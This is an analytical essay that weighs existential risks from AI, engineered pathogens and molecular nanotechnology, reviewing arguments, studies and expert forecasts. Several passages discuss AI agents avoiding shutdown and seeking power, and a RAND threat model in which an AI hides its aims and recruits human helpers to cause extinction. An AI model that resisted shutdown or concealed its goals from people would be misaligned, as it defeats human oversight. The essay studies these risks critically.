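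Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one. The first is that power would help agents with many different goals, the second is that many agents would therefore pursue it, and the third is that many would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control. The argument about extinction depends on the third, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. He says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law.

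Some researchers have tried to prove a version of instrumental convergence mathematically. Thorstad concentrates on a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which models an agent moving between states, each with its own reward. They define the power of a state *s* as:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, and *V*\*(*s*) is the largest total reward the agent can collect from *s* onward. The discount rate *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have. An agent has more power in this sense when it is better placed to achieve whatever goal it may have.

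Turner and colleagues prove that when one choice keeps open everything that another does and more, it tends to be the better choice under most ways of shuffling the rewards. Suppose, for example, that shutting down leads to one final state and staying on lets the agent choose among three. If we assign four different rewards to these four states in every possible order, the highest reward belongs to one of the stay-on states three times out of four. Shutdown closes off nearly every option, so agents avoid it under most shufflings of the rewards. Turner and colleagues conjecture that such agents would also gather resources at the expense of everyone else.

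Thorstad replies that avoiding shutdown is not the same as taking over the world. Under the formula, an agent that wanted to save whales would also gain power by being well placed to save them. He then imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. Dreamland offers more options than the outside world, so by the same theorem most agents would choose to go there. If they really would, we have an easy way to make AI safe. But if they would recognize that all the sheep-counting is much the same, we can learn little about how a real agent behaves by counting its options.

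Thorstad also questions what the shuffling shows. He would rather help an old woman cross the road than rob her. A shuffled version of him would prefer to rob her, but this doesn't mean that he came close to being a robber, because he got his values from his upbringing, not by chance. An AI likewise gets its goals from training, and even imperfect training might make catastrophic goals very unlikely.

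These are strong objections to the theorem, but the last one works only if training succeeds reasonably well, an assumption disputed in the previous step of the argument. Someone who expects training to produce strange goals doesn't need the theorem, only the ordinary observation that an agent with an ambitious goal usually does better if nobody can stop it. Thorstad also sets a demanding standard by asking for proof that a *wide range* of agents would pursue catastrophic amounts of power. Carlsmith's premise is that *some* misaligned systems will, and one might be enough if it were sufficiently capable. Thorstad shows that the leading arguments don't establish a high risk, but he doesn't show, or claim to show, that the risk is negligible.

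### Could people regain control?

Even a power-seeking AI would be a temporary problem if people could defeat it. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress*, published in *Science* in 2024, lists an "irreversible loss of human control" among the dangers of autonomous AI. In Swoboda and colleagues' reconstruction of the argument, a superintelligent system would foresee attempts to switch it off and plan better than the people making them. One popular objection, which they call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, is that people would have many chances to step in before a system became that capable. Those chances would help only if people noticed the danger and agreed to act on it.

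Three researchers at the research organisation RAND examined whether an AI that wanted to kill everyone could do it. Michael Vermeer, who led the 2025 study, described the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it by considering nuclear war, pathogens and climate change as possible means.

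The team expected some people to survive, and perhaps rebuild, even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. It also thought people could survive ordinary global warming by moving towards the poles. But it thought pathogens could plausibly cause human extinction, and so could the mass production of industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide does.

Any such plan would be immensely difficult. The AI would need extinction as an objective, control over the physical systems that create the threat, and the ability to win human helpers while hiding what it was doing. It would also have to keep running after society collapsed to deal with the survivors. Vermeer says an AI lacking any one of these would fail, but that someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

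RAND's requirement that the AI *aim* at extinction may be too strict. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe an AI that changes the Earth's environment on a huge scale for its own purposes and is indifferent to whether people survive. It would still need vast physical power and have to be able to operate without human workers. Tallinn told Manifold that his main argument is now the prospect of a self-sustaining AI, which could build its own infrastructure and improve itself without human help. If he is right, the number of things an AI still needs people for is a better warning sign than its test scores.

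The study also covers only part of existential risk. An AI that took permanent control but left everyone alive might cause an existential catastrophe without meeting RAND's test. Thorstad notes, however, that humanity could lose some kinds of power without the result being nearly that bad. Vermeer recommends AI safety research but opposes shutting down AI development, because people care a great deal about its benefits. The campaign group Existential Risk Observatory objects in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that many leading AI researchers take the danger more seriously. That is a reason to re-examine RAND's assumptions, but it does not identify a mistake in them.

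### Why a designed disease could be worse than a natural one

The 1918 influenza pandemic killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, and by one estimate, epidemics brought by European colonists killed 90% of the indigenous people of the Americas. But ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins know of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could cause human extinction by itself. It would have to infect almost everyone and kill or sterilize almost all of them.

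Evolution does not tend to produce such a disease, because natural selection favours pathogens that spread, and killing every host gives them no advantage. Someone who wanted to do as much harm as possible could select for harm directly, combine several agents and release them in many places at once. Natural history therefore gives no clear upper limit on the harm a deliberate attack might do, just as it gives none for AI.

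Killing everyone would still be far harder than killing most people. With 8 billion people alive, a disease that infected everybody and killed 99.99% would leave 800,000 survivors. If it infected only 90% of people, more than 800 million would survive. Vermeer says a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. RAND thought a combination of pathogens could probably be designed to kill nearly everyone infected. It saw isolated communities as the main obstacle to extinction, because they would cut themselves off as soon as they understood the threat. Millett and Snyder-Beattie, whose cost model supports spending on biosecurity, judged the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen to be extremely low, though they didn't rule it out.

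Pathogens could also cause extinction less directly. A pandemic might keep so many workers at home that supplies of food, water and power failed, and an attack on crops could cause famine without infecting anyone. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins suggest that the most plausible route to extinction may be one or more pathogens combined with other disasters. This makes the threat broader but also harder to estimate, since each further disaster has to happen and reach the people the disease missed.

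### More people who could do it

Few people want to kill everyone, and even fewer have been able to try. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose beliefs were close to apocalyptic, tried to make an anthrax weapon and carried out deadly nerve agent attacks in the 1990s. Although it had money and followers, it never caused an epidemic.

Progress in biology lowers the cost, skill and equipment required for a global biological attack. Suppose, with invented figures, that each group able to launch one has a 1 in 100,000 chance of trying in a given year. The chance that at least one group will try that year is about 0.1% if there are 100 such groups, and 63% if there are 100,000. The risk can therefore grow enormously as more people gain the ability, even if no one becomes more malicious. These figures cover only attempts, and defences may also improve.

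AI matters here because it might supply the missing expertise. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on biology problems solved on a computer. Those who could use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, were about four times as accurate as those who had only the internet. Novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four problem sets for which expert scores were available. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

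Laboratory work also requires practical skill, which is hard to learn from text. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices with such work, in a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on a series of tasks chosen to model the production of a virus. Of the 77 who had language models as well as the internet, 4 completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

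That result is reassuring, but the trial was too small to rule out a large effect. Even if 10 people in the AI group had succeeded and only 5 in the other, the difference would not have been statistically significant. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an analysis that Hong and colleagues added after seeing the results, AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made people less successful, to 2.62.

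Other features of the trial make its results hard to apply directly to the real world. The researchers used models without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests, so people using ordinary commercial products might get less help. But developers have replaced those models with more capable ones since 2025, and practised users might get more out of them than beginners did. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, and the group with AI thought less of the AI's help as the weeks went by. A lack of practical skills held the novices back, so the trial also can't show how much AI would help a trained biologist, who already has those skills.

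Some dangers would come from scientists who mean no harm. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at making mirror bacteria. Many molecules in living things can exist in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves, and all known life uses the same form of each basic building block. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. The biologists warned that predators and immune systems would probably fail to control it, so it could spread through the environment and infect people, animals and plants. They described a possible risk "of unprecedented scope and scale".

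Mirror life might overcome the main obstacle to extinction by disease, which is that remote communities can shut out infected visitors. A mirror bacterium could still reach them through the soil and kill their crops. Nobody has made such an organism, so the warning is based on what biologists know about ordinary life, and they can't test it without creating the danger they fear. Little would be lost by stopping the research while few people are close to succeeding, which also makes precaution unusually attractive here.

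### How the two differ for a funder

The evidence that pathogens can cause mass death is firmer than the evidence that AI can. Natural pandemics have killed millions, governments have built biological weapons, and at least one cult has tried to build them. It is uncertain whether a pathogen could go further and cause extinction. Much more of the argument about AI is uncertain, because no system has tried to disempower humanity and the best evidence concerns smaller failures. But the evidence about AI can grow quickly, because researchers can test each new system for bad behaviour under controlled conditions, while nobody can responsibly create the worst possible pathogen to see what it does.

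The two risks also differ in timing. Laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks are possible now, and better disease monitoring would also help against the next natural outbreak. The danger of losing control over AI depends on systems that may arrive soon or much later. Carlsmith's premises cover the period to 2070, whereas the 272 experts in the survey Axios reported were asked about catastrophes between 2025 and 2030. AI research also becomes outdated quickly, as the models in the Hong trial were already doing when the results came out six months later, so early funding may go to studying systems that nobody uses any more.

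A catastrophe caused by AI would be more likely to be permanent than one caused by a pathogen. An epidemic usually fades once it runs out of people to infect, which gives the survivors a chance to rebuild. A hostile AI could look for the survivors, and an AI in control of the world might never let them rebuild. A funder who follows Parfit in caring most about the lost future therefore has a strong reason to favour work on AI. If only people alive today count, a plague that killed 90% of them would be almost as bad as extinction, and the better evidence about pathogens matters more. Thorstad thinks that doubts about AI should also make poverty and global health more attractive by comparison. However, some projects reduce both dangers. A developer that stops its models from helping people make biological weapons makes an engineered pandemic less likely, whether or not AI ever seeks power.

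## How the case for molecular manufacturing risk has fared

Joy, Bostrom and the founders of the Cambridge centre all named nanotechnology alongside AI and biotechnology as a possible cause of human extinction. Funders who later examined it gave it a much lower priority, although nobody had proved that the technology could not work. This matters to the wider case for prioritising unlikely existential threats, because people made their early estimates for nanotechnology in much the same way as those for AI.

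### What Drexler proposed

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined "assemblers", tiny programmable machines that would bond atoms into almost any stable pattern and could build copies of themselves. His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) described something closer to a factory. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a review by the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, describes this "nanofactory" as a machine the size of a desktop printer or larger that would take in simple molecules containing common elements such as carbon and oxygen. It would follow a data file, as a 3D printer does. Its smallest devices would hold reactive molecules and bring them together in a set order, and larger devices would join the resulting parts into a finished object. Drexler considers the popular phrase "atom by atom" inaccurate because the devices would position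 molecules, not loose atoms.

Such a factory would be fast because its parts would be small. A part a million times smaller travels a millionth of the distance, so it can repeat its movement a million times as often. *Nanosystems* proposes devices that perform over a million operations a second and together build a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms. If each operation added one atom, the factory would need about 5 × 10^15 devices to finish in that time. Nobody could build that many devices one at a time, so the proposal depends on machines that help make more machines.

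Most of today's nanotechnology is not molecular manufacturing. The US government uses the word "nanotechnology" for any work that controls matter at scales of about 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). This includes carbon nanotubes, DNA folded into shapes, and microscopes that can move single atoms, none of which can build a large object to a programmed design. Phoenix and Treder (2008), in *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk*, judged that most nanoscale technologies pose no significant global catastrophic risk but that molecular manufacturing may pose several.

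### Runaway machines and cheap weapons

In the "grey goo" scenario, tiny machines that copy themselves outcompete living things and consume the Earth's resources. Bostrom treated accidental and deliberate versions separately in 2002. He ranked the accident only sixth among the ways humanity might suddenly die out, because engineers could guard against it by avoiding self-copying, keeping the machines in sealed containers, or making them depend on a chemical that does not exist in the wild.

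He ranked the deliberate release of such machines first among the dangers. He imagined robots the size of bacteria that could eat the biosphere, poison it or block out sunlight. He expected a destructive robot to be much easier to develop than a worldwide defence against it, and he noted that its makers would need no rare isotopes or large, conspicuous factories. He also feared an arms race in which each country would have strong reasons to keep building weapons and, in a crisis, to strike first.

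Two years later, Drexler and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*. They accepted that the laws of physics permit runaway replicators, but argued that molecular manufacturing doesn't need them. As Drexler explained in Times Higher Education, systems that do not copy themselves would be simpler and more efficient. A nanofactory could make parts that fit together to form another nanofactory, so output could grow exponentially without any single device being able to reproduce. A nanofactory also couldn't spread in the wild, because it would sit on a bench and need a supply of suitable chemicals.

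This reasoning removes most of the worry about accidents, but not about weapons. *Nanosystems* suggests that a production system could double its own capacity in under 10,000 seconds. At that rate, and with enough power and raw material, one kilogram of factory would grow to about 400 kilograms after a day and 160 tonnes after two. Its owner could then switch all of it to making weapons. Open Philanthropy guessed that the most worrying products would include new types of drones and centrifuges for enriching uranium. A government with a lead might gain a decisive military advantage, its rivals might attack to prevent this, and a terrorist group might be able to arm itself cheaply.

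Drexler complained that talk of grey goo had distracted people from strategic questions. Phoenix thought someone would probably try to make grey goo eventually, but both men expected other dangers to be more likely and to come sooner. Shifting the focus from grey goo to weapons made the threat more believable but less clearly existential. Machines that ate the biosphere would kill everyone, while cheap centrifuges would help more people get nuclear weapons, so much of the resulting danger is already part of the risk of nuclear war. A forecaster who treats molecular manufacturing as a separate extinction risk has to explain how its weapons could cause extinction when nuclear weapons probably could not.

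### Could anyone build it?

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize, was Drexler's best-known critic. In 2001 he wrote that self-replicating mechanical nanobots "are simply not possible in our world". *Scientific American* published his two main objections that year. A machine that controlled every atom in a chemical reaction would need several fingers in a tiny space, but fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, because atoms would bond to them and stay bonded. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out that these objections apply to building things by positioning molecules, rather than to self-copying. If Smalley was right, the safer nanofactory would not work either, which would remove the danger from its weapons as well as from grey goo.

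The two men's exchange of letters appeared in the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, with an introduction by Baum (2003). Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines that carry out reactions and build proteins in living cells, make precise products without gripping each atom. A device only has to bring two reactive molecules together in the right position, since the atoms in each molecule are already bonded to their neighbours.

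Smalley then asked what would replace the enzymes. He argued that real enzymes work in water and can't make anything unstable in water, so a machine based on them could never produce steel, a silicon crystal or most other materials of modern technology. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would do the work that water and random motion do in a cell, and would keep apart molecules that might react in unwanted ways. He added that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond with reactions in solution or from vapour.

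Smalley was not persuaded. He wrote that pushing two molecules together will usually cause some reaction, but rarely the right one, just as pushing a boy and a girl together does not make them fall in love. He had seen no convincing argument that Drexler could rely on more than "a very, very short list" of reactions.

The claim about water is the weaker of Smalley's two later objections, since chemists carry out many precise reactions without it. In a letter reprinted in *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004), published by the Foresight Institute, which he co-founded, Drexler said he had heard of scientists who shared Smalley's conclusions, but of none who would endorse that claim. The objection about the short list is harder to answer. Drexler advised changing the conditions or choosing a different product whenever a reaction went wrong, and so conceded that some products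 may be out of reach. Only experiments can show how many products would still be possible. But a factory that could work with only a few materials might still produce dangerous weapons.

The two men also argued about the public effects of the idea, though this doesn't help settle their dispute over the chemistry. Smalley had read 30 essays by Houston schoolchildren and found that nearly half assumed self-replicating nanobots were possible. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. Drexler thought false reassurance was the greater danger, and that a country that failed to develop molecular manufacturing would in effect disarm itself.

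### What the scientific academies concluded

*Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, published by the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering in July 2004, called for urgent research on the health and environmental effects of nanoparticles. On molecular manufacturing, the academies said they had "seen no evidence of the possibility of such nanoscale machines" in peer-reviewed work, and no interest from mainstream science or industry in developing them.

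The report dismissed the subject without examining it closely. Open Philanthropy found that only two pages discussed it. Those pages relied on the letters between Drexler and Smalley, one paper by Drexler and Phoenix, and the opinion of the Harvard chemist George Whitesides. They also seemed to address the older idea of assemblers more than the nanofactory.

The US National Academy of Sciences discussed molecular manufacturing in four pages of a 2006 review requested by Congress. The review committee identified no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations, but did not think they could reliably predict the speed, error rates or range of reactions that real systems would achieve. It found his proposals hard to judge because they fell outside both ordinary science, which seeks new knowledge, and ordinary engineering, which designs things that people can build fairly soon. The committee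 recommended funding experiments to test the theory.

Open Philanthropy later interviewed five specialists, including Drexler and Phoenix. They generally thought some form of the technology was possible in principle, but disagreed about how much of it was. The physicist Philip Moriarty expected it to work only with a limited range of materials. Drexler hoped that soft machines built from biological molecules would help people make the hard, dry machines of a nanofactory. The physicist Richard Jones could not see how anyone would make that transition, but could not rule it out.

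### From equal billing to the margins

For *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008), Sandberg and Bostrom asked participants at an Oxford conference for their best guesses about disasters before 2100. Nanotechnology still ranked with AI in the median answers, which are shown in the table.

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
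| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

Participants thought nanotechnology weapons were ten times as likely as a nanotechnology accident to cause extinction, which fits the shift that Phoenix and Drexler had encouraged. But 5% is surprisingly high for weapons that depend on a technology whose feasibility the NAS had been unable to judge two years earlier. Someone might reach that figure by giving molecular manufacturing a 50% chance of arriving by 2100 and its weapons a 10% chance of then killing everyone. Someone who expected the technology to produce mainly drones and centrifuges would have trouble defending the 10%. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results with a grain of salt.

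Open Philanthropy published its review in June 2015 as a shallow investigation, the brief kind it used to decide what to study further. The review concluded that the technology "does not yet pose a significant risk". Drexler and Phoenix, the most optimistic of the five specialists about timing, thought a version that could change society might arrive within a decade, but only with substantial investment and agreement about how to proceed. The specialists thought that anyone watching the field closely would almost certainly see dangerous capabilities coming, unless a government developed the technology in secret.

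The field clearly met the criterion of neglectedness. The US government planned to spend more than $1.5 billion on nanotechnology in 2015, but no focused programme pursued molecular manufacturing. The Foresight Institute had revenue of about $814,000 in 2013, and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing had $2,194.

The risk was difficult for funders to reduce. They could pay for meetings to settle whether the technology was feasible, but similar efforts had struggled. They could pay for policy research, but governments would have little use for advice about a machine that most scientists did not expect. Richard Jones estimated that about $150 million over ten years would significantly enlarge the field, but the money might also bring nanotechnology weapons closer. AI already had technical safety research programmes, but Drexler knew of none for molecular manufacturing, though he suggested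 designing nanofactories that could make only a limited range of products, excluding weapons.

Open Philanthropy did not drop the subject at once. Its *Dr. Adam Marblestone, MIT Synthetic Neurobiology Group and MIT Media Lab* (2016) records a further conversation with Marblestone and Drexler about molecular 3D printing and the funding it would need. In *The Precipice*, Ord placed nanotechnology in a group of other human-made risks and gave the whole group a 1 in 50 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century, compared with 1 in 10 for AI.

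The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours gives similar reasons for caution in *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*. It may be too early for anyone to influence how the technology develops, warning signs such as new commercial research groups are very likely to appear, and campaigning about the danger might attract the investment that creates it. Even so, 80,000 Hours rates the problem as potentially one of the best to work on for people with the right skills.

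Advanced AI could change these judgements about timing. Drexler blames slow progress on doubts about feasibility and the lack of a coordinated engineering effort. If he is right, AI systems that can design thousands of molecular parts to work together might remove much of the delay. Richard Jones thinks progress has been slow mainly because the science is hard, in which case AI would help less, because even excellent designs would have to be tested in slow, difficult experiments. A donor who expects AI to bring nanofactories sooner also has a reason to prioritise AI, and so may rank nanotechnology low without thinking the danger is low.

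### Tallinn's two lists

Tallinn's interviews seem to show the same decline. In the 2015 interview that Afflictor reprinted in part, he named synthetic biology, AI and nanotechnology. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century* (2021), he listed his top three existential risks as AI, synthetic biology and "unknown unknowns". He said he was leaving the third place open because people had conceived of the first two less than a century ago, so another contender could easily appear in the next century. Protothema's *These are the 3 existential threats for humanity* relays a similar list from a CNBC interview. It prints the third item as "known unknowns", but Tallinn describes these as things people may not yet be able to think about, which fits the podcast's wording better.

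Tallinn's 2015 list gave examples of technologies that markets might fail to steer and ended with "and so on", while his 2021 list ranked risks. He may have thought nanotechnology less urgent than AI all along, so the interviews don't prove that he changed his mind. They do show that by 2021 he considered it less pressing than threats nobody had yet imagined.

### Did people learn, or had they guessed too high?

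On a favourable reading, funders sensibly lowered the priority of molecular manufacturing in response to evidence about feasibility and timing, which people who cling to a fear don't usually do. They had asked specialists, found no programme that could soon produce a nanofactory, and moved their attention to technologies that were advancing faster. Open Philanthropy also suggested that a funder could monitor the technology and perhaps support more research as advanced capabilities came nearer.

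However, the evidence about feasibility had hardly changed. There was no generally accepted proof or refutation in 2002, and Open Philanthropy knew of none in 2015. A lack of progress is some evidence against a technology, but not much if few people are working on it. Suppose a forecaster in 2002 thought molecular manufacturing had a 50% chance of being feasible and that, if it was, researchers had a 30% chance of making clear progress by 2015. Seeing no clear progress by then should lower the forecaster's 50% only to about 41%. Slow progress was a much better reason to postpone work on the danger than to rule it out.

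Sceptics can argue that a vivid scenario and a serious-looking technical book persuaded intelligent people to rank an unbuilt machine alongside nuclear war before independent experts had checked whether it would work. One man had done a substantial fraction of the research, and even Open Philanthropy's review relied heavily on his views. The futurist Ray Kurzweil was as confident about the benefits. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* (2003), he predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would provide tools to fight poverty and disease and clean up the environment.

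Repeated forecasts from the same people would help to decide between these readings. If they had learned from evidence, their estimates of the chance that molecular manufacturing would arrive by a given date should have fallen most, and they should be able to name the findings that changed their minds. If they had mainly followed their colleagues' interests, their estimates would have fallen as AI became more prominent, even if their views on nanotechnology's chemistry and timing stayed the same. The 2008 medians and Ord's 2020 figure don't show which reading is right, because they come from different people and cover different events.

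Experiments could also change this assessment. If chemists showed that machines could reliably position molecules to make many kinds of products, the early worry would look reasonable and the later neglect premature. If they kept finding that only a few reactions worked, Smalley's short list would be a good reason to think the 5% estimate had always been too high.

On present evidence, funders had good reasons to wait, and the high early estimates of risk were poorly justified. This is a reason not to treat the survey's equally high figure for AI as evidence of danger. It is much weaker evidence about AI itself, because researchers can now test working AI systems, whereas those who debated nanofactories had only designs and calculations.

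## Where the probability estimates come from and how far to trust them

Shulman and Thornley took their probabilities from Ord, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie took one of theirs from an informal conference survey. Most published figures for existential risk also began with somebody asking a person or a group for a subjective probability. Two such figures may differ because the people disagreed, or only because they answered different questions.

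In the 2008 conference survey, Sandberg and Bostrom also asked about human extinction from all causes before 2100, and the median answer was 19%. They did not report how many people answered. They left out blank responses, some of which may have meant zero, so the medians may be too high. They also warned of unpacking bias, the tendency to judge a danger more probable when it is split into named parts. Ord's estimate of one in six is one philosopher's considered judgement.

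Two larger projects followed. The first was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity between June and October 2022 (Karger, *Forecasting existential risks*, 2023). Eighty were experts and 89 were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. The second is a series of surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains the survey methods. The latest round dates from December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, summarises them.

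All the estimates in the table are medians except Ord's.

| Threat | Estimate | Who answered, how and when | Event | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 19% | Conference participants, informal survey, 2008 | Extinction | 2100 |
| All causes | 1 in 6 | Ord, personal judgement, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | A century |
| All causes | 6% | 80 experts, tournament, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 |
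| All causes | 1% | 89 superforecasters, tournament, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 |
| AI | 5% | Conference participants, 2008 | Extinction | 2100 |
| AI | 1 in 10 | Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | A century |
| AI | 3% | AI experts, tournament, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 |
| AI | 0.38% | Superforecasters, tournament, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 |
| AI | 5% | 1,321 AI researchers, survey, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None |
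| AI | 10% | AI researchers, survey of 1,580, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None |
| Engineered pathogens | 2% | Conference participants, 2008 | Extinction | 2100 |
| Engineered pathogens | 1 in 30 | Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | A century |
| Engineered pathogens | 1% | Biology experts, tournament, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | Superforecasters, tournament, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 |

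The tournament's organisers counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. The AI researchers estimated something much broader, the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", at any time. Even if the two groups agreed about everything, that probability would be higher than the probability of extinction by 2100. AI Impacts acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the researchers' estimate refers to literal extinction, but says some evidence suggests the share is low.

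In the tournament, the experts' estimate of the risk of extinction by AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. For pathogens it was a hundred times as high, though the gap in percentage points was smaller. These differences affect Thorstad's version of the pandemic calculation. If the period to 2100 is treated as a full century and every later century is assumed to be equally dangerous, the experts' figures of 1% from pathogens and 6% in total give a cost of $150 per life-year for the $250 billion health project. The superforecasters' figures of 0.01% and 1% give $2,500. The costs differ by much less than a hundredfold because the superforecasters also expect humanity to survive longer, so preventing extinction would save more life-years.

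### What the newest figures measure

The median answer in the survey of AI researchers doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in the newest round. A few people changing their minds can cause a jump like this, because people tend to answer in round numbers and the median moves from one to the next. Across the three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. If two in every hundred had answered 5% instead, the median would have fallen below 10% again. The mean for the general question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

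Asked about the next thirty years, 83% of the same respondents said the use of AI to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said so of a powerful AI with badly set goals, according to Portfolio. They split almost evenly on the best pace of progress for the next five years, with 34% wanting it faster, 34% slower and 29% at the current speed. A researcher can assign a 10% chance to the end of human control and still not put that risk first, so the argument for priority has to justify the step from the estimate to the ranking.

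The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, also surveys a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a recent survey that asked for the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population. The results, from late spring 2026, appear in insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article. The median expert gave 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4%. When told to assume rapid progress in AI, both groups roughly doubled their estimates.

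Killing a tenth of humanity is a far lower threshold than extinction, so these numbers don't belong beside the extinction estimates in the table. They can be compared with the tournament's medians for a similar catastrophe by 2100, which were 12% among AI experts and 2.1% among superforecasters. The superforecasters' figure has hardly changed, while the experts' has more than halved. But the panel consists of different experts, so the drop doesn't show that anyone became less worried.

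*Catastrophe* can mean something much less severe than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030. Those outcomes included a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which one very bad cyberattack might cause. The finding supports spending on AI risks in general, but it provides almost no evidence about extinction.

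In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). That is at least five times the panel experts' median for a smaller catastrophe by 2050. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites higher figures from two other researchers. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%, without giving a date in the statement cited. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. All three know the technology well, but reporters seek out alarming numbers, so their statements are a poor guide to what most researchers think.

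### When AI arrives is a separate question

News reports often mix extinction estimates with forecasts of when machines will match people. In the survey of AI researchers, "high-level machine intelligence" means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than humans. Respondents gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2059 in 2022, by 2047 in 2023 and by 2042 in the newest round. Their median probability estimate for an outcome as bad as extinction stayed at 5% in the first three surveys, even though the 50% date moved twelve years closer between 2022 and 2023.

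The dates also depend on how the question is worded. The newest survey's estimate for when machines could automate every occupation was 2098, more than half a century later than its estimate for every task. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the well-documented biases of expert surveys.

Superforecasters are the clearest example of how people can expect faster AI progress without expecting more danger from it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of when an AI will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. Superforecasters now expect faster progress on this measure, yet they put the probability of an AI catastrophe about half as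 high as the experts do.

### Why four months of argument changed so little

Forecasting tournaments normally reward people whose predictions turn out to be right. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) explained in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* why this suits existential risk badly. Feedback comes slowly, and it is hard to find early events that stand in for the distant ones. Forecasters also can't be rewarded after an extinction they correctly predicted.

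The organisers tried to work around this. Participants first made forecasts alone, then debated in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, and then in teams that combined the two groups. Finally, they examined another team's written case. The organisers rewarded accuracy on questions that would resolve soon, as well as explanations that persuaded others. For questions about the distant future, they rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say, on the theory that someone who understands the arguments on all sides will do this well.

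After millions of words and thousands of forecasts, the two groups still disagreed almost as much as before. Karger called it a puzzle that people with a reason to persuade one another had failed to converge.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, later suggested why forecasters still disagreed after sharing their evidence. Ideal reasoners should have moved closer together, but ordinary people may look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when the outcome is too distant for a wrong forecast to embarrass them. As this explanation predicts, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. However, a person who believed that AI would become dangerous only after several decades would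 also make extreme forecasts only for the long run.

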